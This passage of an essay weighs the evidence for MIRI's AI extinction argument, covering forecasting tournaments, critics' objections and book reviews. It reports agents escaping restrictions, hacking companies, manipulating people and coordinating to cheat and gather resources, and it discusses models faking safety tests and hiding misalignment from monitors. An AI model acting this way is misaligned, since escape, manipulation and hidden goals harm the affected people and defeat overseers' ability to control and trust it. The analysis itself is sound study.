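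MIRI's position is coherent but difficult to check, because an AI that cares about people and one that has only learned what people approve of may behave identically while people supervise them.

### How much should cooperative models change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule can show how, here with invented numbers. Suppose someone is 90% confident in MIRI's view and gives the other 10% to a rival view on which alignment is manageable. Suppose also that today's models were 80% likely to be cooperative in ordinary use if MIRI's view is right, and 95% likely if the rival view is right.

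Suppose that MIRI is right in 900 of 1,000 possible worlds, and that cooperative models appear in 720 of those 900 and in 95 of the other 100. Someone who observes cooperative models is then in one of 815 worlds. MIRI is right in 720 of them, so the observation lowers this person's confidence in MIRI's case from 90% to about 88%.

Now suppose MIRI's view had made cooperative models only 20% likely. They would appear in 18 of the 90 worlds where MIRI is right. That is 18 of the 27.5 worlds with cooperative models, so confidence in MIRI's view would fall to about 65%.

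MIRI's defenders can therefore consistently say that friendly chatbots barely affect their case, provided that friendly chatbots were likely on MIRI's view. Outsiders can check that condition only against what MIRI wrote beforehand, so the dispute over a 2007 essay matters. Small changes can also add up. Ten independent observations like the first would bring 90% down to about 62%, but successive models come from the same few companies, which train them in similar ways, so they are not independent observations.

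### *AGI Ruin* after four years

In spring 2026 a LessWrong member who is not an alignment researcher compared each item in *AGI Ruin* with the AI systems that companies had built since. The reviewer still agreed with most of it but now thought less of Yudkowsky's reasoning and more of Christiano's. In 2022 Christiano had expected developers to train models on many short tasks, and these models to speed up work such as software engineering by collaborating closely with people. This described the industry well by 2026.

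The reviewer's main complaint is that *AGI Ruin* warns about systems that are "sufficiently powerful" or at a "dangerous level of intelligence" without specifying how capable those systems would be. Companies hope to make each new model only slightly more capable than the last and to correct problems as they go. Whether this can work depends on how capable a system can get before their methods fail, and readers can't learn that from *AGI Ruin*.

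Yudkowsky made almost the same complaint about optimists in his conversation with Shah. He says that people talk about an AI that "just helps humans" without deciding what it does. They picture it designing nanotechnology when asked whether it is powerful, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked whether it is safe. His complaint is fair, but his own list is still vague.

Commenters raised several good objections to the review. One said the gap between the two forecasters was not so large, since Christiano had lost the Olympiad bet and had recently lowered his probability of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, to 40%. Another disputed the reviewer's treatment of item 8, where Yudkowsky says that an AI that can drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. The reviewer had answered that companies spend billions training models in particular skills, and that models improve at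 those skills much faster than at others. The commenter replied that those skills are software engineering and AI research, which are among the most dangerous, and that Yudkowsky had never denied that a chess program can be good only at chess. The reviewer also agreed to withdraw a section on item 19, which concerns pointing an AI's goals at the world instead of at its own inputs, because the section attacked a weaker argument than Yudkowsky's.

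The most serious objection is that danger may not grow as smoothly as ability. One commenter imagined a company whose successive models all look fairly harmless, until one that is only slightly better fakes its safety tests, is deployed inside the company and escapes. In that case, Christiano could be right about every step along the way and Yudkowsky could still be right about the end. A long run of safe models would also be little evidence that the next one is safe, and nobody in the discussion could say at what level of ability the change would come.

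The same problem affects any test based on AI's ability to do alignment research safely. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that an AI able to do alignment research better than people would be dangerous because of how powerful that work is. If AI did such research safely, that should count against his view. One commenter thought AI had already produced stronger published results in safety research than in research on making AI more capable. Another answered that these results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. Unless the two sides agree beforehand on which research would count, they can continue this dispute indefinitely.

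Yudkowsky has sometimes been more specific. In September 2022 he set up a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. His bets lowered the market's probability to 25%. But a commenter noted that a "no" could mean either that models are hard to read or that the patterns inside them are simple.

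### The agents that got out

The reviewer wrote that the failures of corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) described in old explanations of AI risk were not showing up in practice. Agents followed new instructions given in the middle of a task. Within months, this assessment looked much too reassuring.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents at OpenAI that began breaking out of their restrictions in May, soon reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. It also describes a similar incident at Anthropic, in which an agent manipulated people, and groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. It adds that OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and that in August the public learned things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Linford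 (2026), in *OpenAI's agents traced as the power to check spreads*, reports that in September independent researchers traced hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, to OpenAI's test agents. The agents had uploaded them in May, two months before they hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The incidents closely resemble the escape story in MIRI's book, and they are strong evidence against the view that AI systems would remain passive tools. But Christiano expected trouble too, and wanted researchers to learn from small failures before the critical try. These incidents were failures that people survived and could study. If such incidents were 90% likely on MIRI's view and 80% likely on Christiano's (both numbers are again invented), someone who began 90% confident in MIRI's view would now be 91% confident.

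The incidents have moved some people much further. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who found *AGI Ruin* intellectually convincing in 2022, but later drifted towards more moderate views and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by MIRI's book. The escapes made the danger feel real to them. This change may be a reasonable correction for someone who had been neglecting the risk, but it is no reason to prefer MIRI's probability to Christiano's.

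How well companies deal with the incidents should be more informative. If developers can find the causes, fix them and build stronger agents that behave well even when they could get away with misbehaving, that would be evidence for Christiano's view. It would be evidence for MIRI's view if the same behaviour kept returning in forms that are harder to detect. This test works only if people can tell an agent that has stopped misbehaving from one that has learned to hide it.

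At present, observations often can't count for or against MIRI's case. *An AI extinction alarm meets 481 million transcripts* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched that many transcripts and found no evidence that its agents were coordinating, but the search could find only coordination that left recognisable traces. A commenter on the 2026 review of *AGI Ruin* argued more broadly that Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment rely substantially on its models being unable to hide it, and so become less reliable as the models improve. If so, outsiders who doubt MIRI's case also have trouble checking the case for reassurance.

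## Are informed outsiders convinced when they examine the case?

In June 2022, the month Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, the Forecasting Research Institute began the closest thing to an experiment on this question, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 80 specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and similar dangers. They made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams for four months and wrote up their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, so the organisers also rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say.

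The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These forecasts include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century, so they are not directly comparable with MIRI's claim. But the organisers later asked people to assume that AI able to replace all human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose only to 1% and the specialists' to 6%. Such AI may still fall short of superintelligence, but doubts about timing explain only a small part of the gap with MIRI.

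Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views, despite the incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will find out for decades who was right.

The teams' written reasons suggest that some of them didn't engage with MIRI's argument. One objection was that AI systems won't have ill intent, but MIRI agrees that they needn't have any, and expects people to die because they are in the way. Another objection, that people in remote places would be hard to kill, does bear on MIRI's fourth step.

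### Sceptics and worriers, eight weeks later

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a few months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues examined this possibility in a follow-up in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

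The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered theirs said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple ignorance of the worried group's case probably doesn't explain the sceptics' doubts, though that case was not necessarily MIRI's.

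Both the worried group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also expected killing everyone to remain difficult and society to respond better. They gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population.

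The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more. One of the most useful tests the groups found was whether, before 2030, evaluators would see an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The agents that escaped in 2026 came fairly close to such a demonstration, so the sceptics' estimates from 2023 are a poor guide to what they would estimate now.

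In 2025 the organisers scored the 38 tournament questions that already had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's account, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky had given it 16%. These forecasts are a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' expectation of slow progress. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and people who were more accurate in the short run did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-run risk.

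### What a failure to persuade proves

Intelligent sceptics spent months on the subject and were not persuaded by MIRI's argument, but they did not persuade the worried participants either. So if failing to persuade opponents counts heavily against an argument, it counts against the sceptics' argument as well as MIRI's.

How much an argument's failure to persuade should count against it depends on how often sound arguments succeed in the same setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sound arguments fail to persuade people in such a tournament 90% of the time and unsound ones fail 95% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that an argument was sound should then be about 49% confident after seeing it fail.

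Persuasion may also have been unusually hard. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details of a question before the feedback arrived. Others thought written comments were a bad way to resolve complicated disagreements. The follow-up fixed some of these problems, but its organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, and such people are harder to persuade than a random sample.

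The tournament is better evidence about MIRI's confidence than about its argument. If understanding the written case made a probability above 90% nearly unavoidable, people who could summarise the arguments for AI risk should have moved some way towards that figure. The worried specialists, who accepted much of the case and had no obvious reason to resist it, finished at 20%.

### Have the critics engaged?

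MIRI's defenders often say that critics don't know the arguments, and this is true of some prominent critics. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case into premises. One is that people who fear AI contradict themselves by imagining a machine clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. But the machine MIRI describes, like Bensinger's genie, understands what people meant and doesn't care.

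Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured this unfamiliarity more systematically by surveying 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics. Instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly all goals call for resources and survival, is central to MIRI's case. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and just 21% knew it well or fairly well.

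People who knew the safety concepts also tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was -0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Respondents' opinions barely changed after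 they read a short passage about AI, whichever passage they got, but none of the passages was by MIRI.

A Harvard audience did hear MIRI's own argument in March 2026. Soares spoke about the book for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares compare 89 audience members' estimates, before and after the event, of how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%.

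Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The case may work best on people who don't know the counterarguments, or the experts, whose initial estimates were similar to everyone else's, may have already heard the case. The result is weak evidence because there were only ten experts, all self-described, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

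MIRI is right that many AI experts haven't engaged with its case, but that can't explain why critics who know the case well disagree. They object to particular steps in the argument.

### Counting possible goals

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute a common argument for MIRI's third step. The argument is that a vast number of goals would lead an AI to behave well in training, but very few are goals people would want it to have, so training will probably produce a bad one.

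Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Take a network trained to tell cats from dogs. Of the mathematical functions that label the training photographs correctly, far more fail on new photographs than succeed. If training picked from these functions at random, the network would be useless on new photographs. Networks usually do well because training strongly favours some functions over others, and counting the functions doesn't show which ones it favours.

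Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things and should have counted the possible settings of a network's weights. Simple functions correspond to many more of these settings than complicated ones do, which helps explain why networks learn so well. This raises the question of whether it is simpler for an AI to want what its makers want, or to want something else and behave well for now. Fernandez's argument that human values take a long description is also about simplicity.

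The reply preserves a form of the argument, but its proponents now need evidence about which goals are simple for a real network. The cats and dogs example also offers limited reassurance, because testing on new photographs is much like the training. MIRI is worried about an AI that has the option of taking over, in a situation unlike any it was trained on. Belrose and Pope have shown that the number of bad goals isn't enough to make a bad outcome likely, but they haven't shown that training will find a good goal.

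### What reward does

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a related objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He says many older discussions of AI risk misunderstand training when they assume that a system trained by reward will want reward and might seize control of whatever provides it. The training procedure uses reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. A system trained to collect coins may end up wanting coins, or just with a habit of moving to the right if the coins were usually there, and in either case it may never think about reward.

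Turner helped prove theorems showing that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep one's options open. People often cited these theorems as evidence that AI would seek power, and he later regretted this use of them. The theorems describe optimal behaviour, which trained networks need not come close to.

MIRI can accept most of this. *AGI Ruin* already states that training a system hard on some measure doesn't make the measure its goal, and MIRI treats this as bad news because it means developers don't choose the goal they get. Turner draws a more hopeful conclusion, that developers can shape an AI's motives by rewarding good behaviour without first finding a perfect formula for human values. His point does little to weaken MIRI's third step. It weakens the second step more, because a network with a collection of learned habits and preferences might never pursue one goal as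 relentlessly as the case requires. MIRI answers that long, hard tasks will select for relentlessness, but the evidence for this is still thin.

### Growth, speed and weaker AIs

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, objects to the way Yudkowsky reasons. He thinks forecasts about a new technology should rest on models already tested against many earlier cases, such as economists' models of growth and innovation. In those cases, improvements mostly came in small pieces from many competing groups that copied and traded with one another, and a single project very rarely overtook the rest of the world.

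Yudkowsky replied that all of these cases come from a world in which human brains stayed much the same. An economy whose researchers can redesign their own minds may not follow the old pattern. This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation, but it supplies no other evidence to replace it. Someone persuaded by his reply should be less sure of slow progress, but not necessarily sure of a sudden leap.

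In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the related claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond humans. He finds too little support for the growth this claim assumes. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances. For instance, keeping up the doubling in the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A process can also stall on its slowest part, such as experiments that can't be sped up. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists his paper among several that find too little support for such premises.

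MIRI's defenders can answer that the case needs AI to become much more capable than people, but doesn't need growth to keep accelerating. Fast chips and many copies might be enough. But this answer weakens the argument for a leap too quick for developers to correct problems along the way. Without that leap, more depends on whether researchers can learn from weaker systems.

Pinker reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Alexander accepts that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and that current methods don't guarantee the right goals. But his estimate is lower than MIRI's because he thinks there may be a period in which AI systems are still too weak to take over, but capable enough to alert people to the problem by misbehaving visibly or to help solve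 it through alignment research.

Yudkowsky thinks, as he said in 2021, that an AI able to give such help would already be dangerous. A weaker system might also hide its goals until it is strong enough to act on them. Both are real possibilities, but neither establishes that the useful period almost certainly won't exist or that people will almost certainly waste it. Someone with Alexander's odds would have to believe one or the other to reach MIRI's.

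The psychologist Steven Pinker has been arguing with Alexander in public since September 2026, but their exchange bears mainly on MIRI's first step. Pinker holds that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising, and that any mind must learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that each generation of GPT has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good argument for progress stopping just below human level. He seems right about that, but a reader who agrees still has to consider five more of MIRI's steps.

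### The reviews of the book

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a single statement of the case by MIRI's own leaders, which the tournament's participants did not. Alexander, one of the more favourable reviewers, thought the book made the basic argument well, and he took its proposal for an international halt seriously, but he still thought doom was less likely than the book claims. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, enjoyed most of the book and agreed with much of its account of the danger, but didn't think it justified the certainty in the title.

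The most important complaint was that the argument skips a step. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, argued in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the claim about having only one try makes sense if AI leaps suddenly from harmless to overwhelming. MIRI used to argue for such a leap at length, but in her view the book still depends on it without arguing for it. Shlegeris similarly wanted more about the period when AI systems are very useful but can't yet defeat humanity, which is the period he studies.

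Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the case doesn't need a sudden leap, because there is a first critical try however gradually AI improves. That is a fair defence of the claim, but it doesn't answer the rest of the complaint. Gradual progress would let people test their methods on systems only slightly weaker than the critical one, and the book would need to explain why that isn't good enough. MIRI discusses many objections in the online supplements, but reviewers could reasonably expect a book meant to stand on its own to address this one.

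The philosopher William MacAskill mostly disagreed with steps that the book does include in its argument. He thought it relied too heavily on the analogy with evolution, given how much more control developers have over training than evolution had over humans. He also thought it moved too quickly from the claim that an AI's goals will be somewhat wrong to the claim that it will try to take over. Humans' goals are imperfectly aligned with one another's, and they usually find ways to coexist. MIRI's answer is that humans coexist because they have similar strength and need each other, which would not be true of people and a superintelligence. A reader can follow both sides from the published texts and decide between them, which counts in favour of the book's clarity.

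Reviewers also criticized the writing. Collier found some of the examples confusing, and Alexander found the story of the escaping AI less convincing than the argument around it. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared following the book's digressions to being shut in a room with annoying students trying mushrooms for the first time. An irritating parable may put readers off, but that doesn't affect whether the premise it illustrates is true.

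Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026), a group of safety specialists, examined the book's argument more systematically than a review would. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they used it to test a method adapted from safety engineering. People using the method set out a claim, the reasoning for it and the evidence under each part. They also look for simplifications and ask whether each one is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. The specialists were able to apply the method to the book, so its argument is orderly enough for outsiders to analyze this way. Engineers normally support a claim with measurements of the system itself, but the specialists found that an argument about something this uncertain may have to rest on structural and theoretical reasoning.
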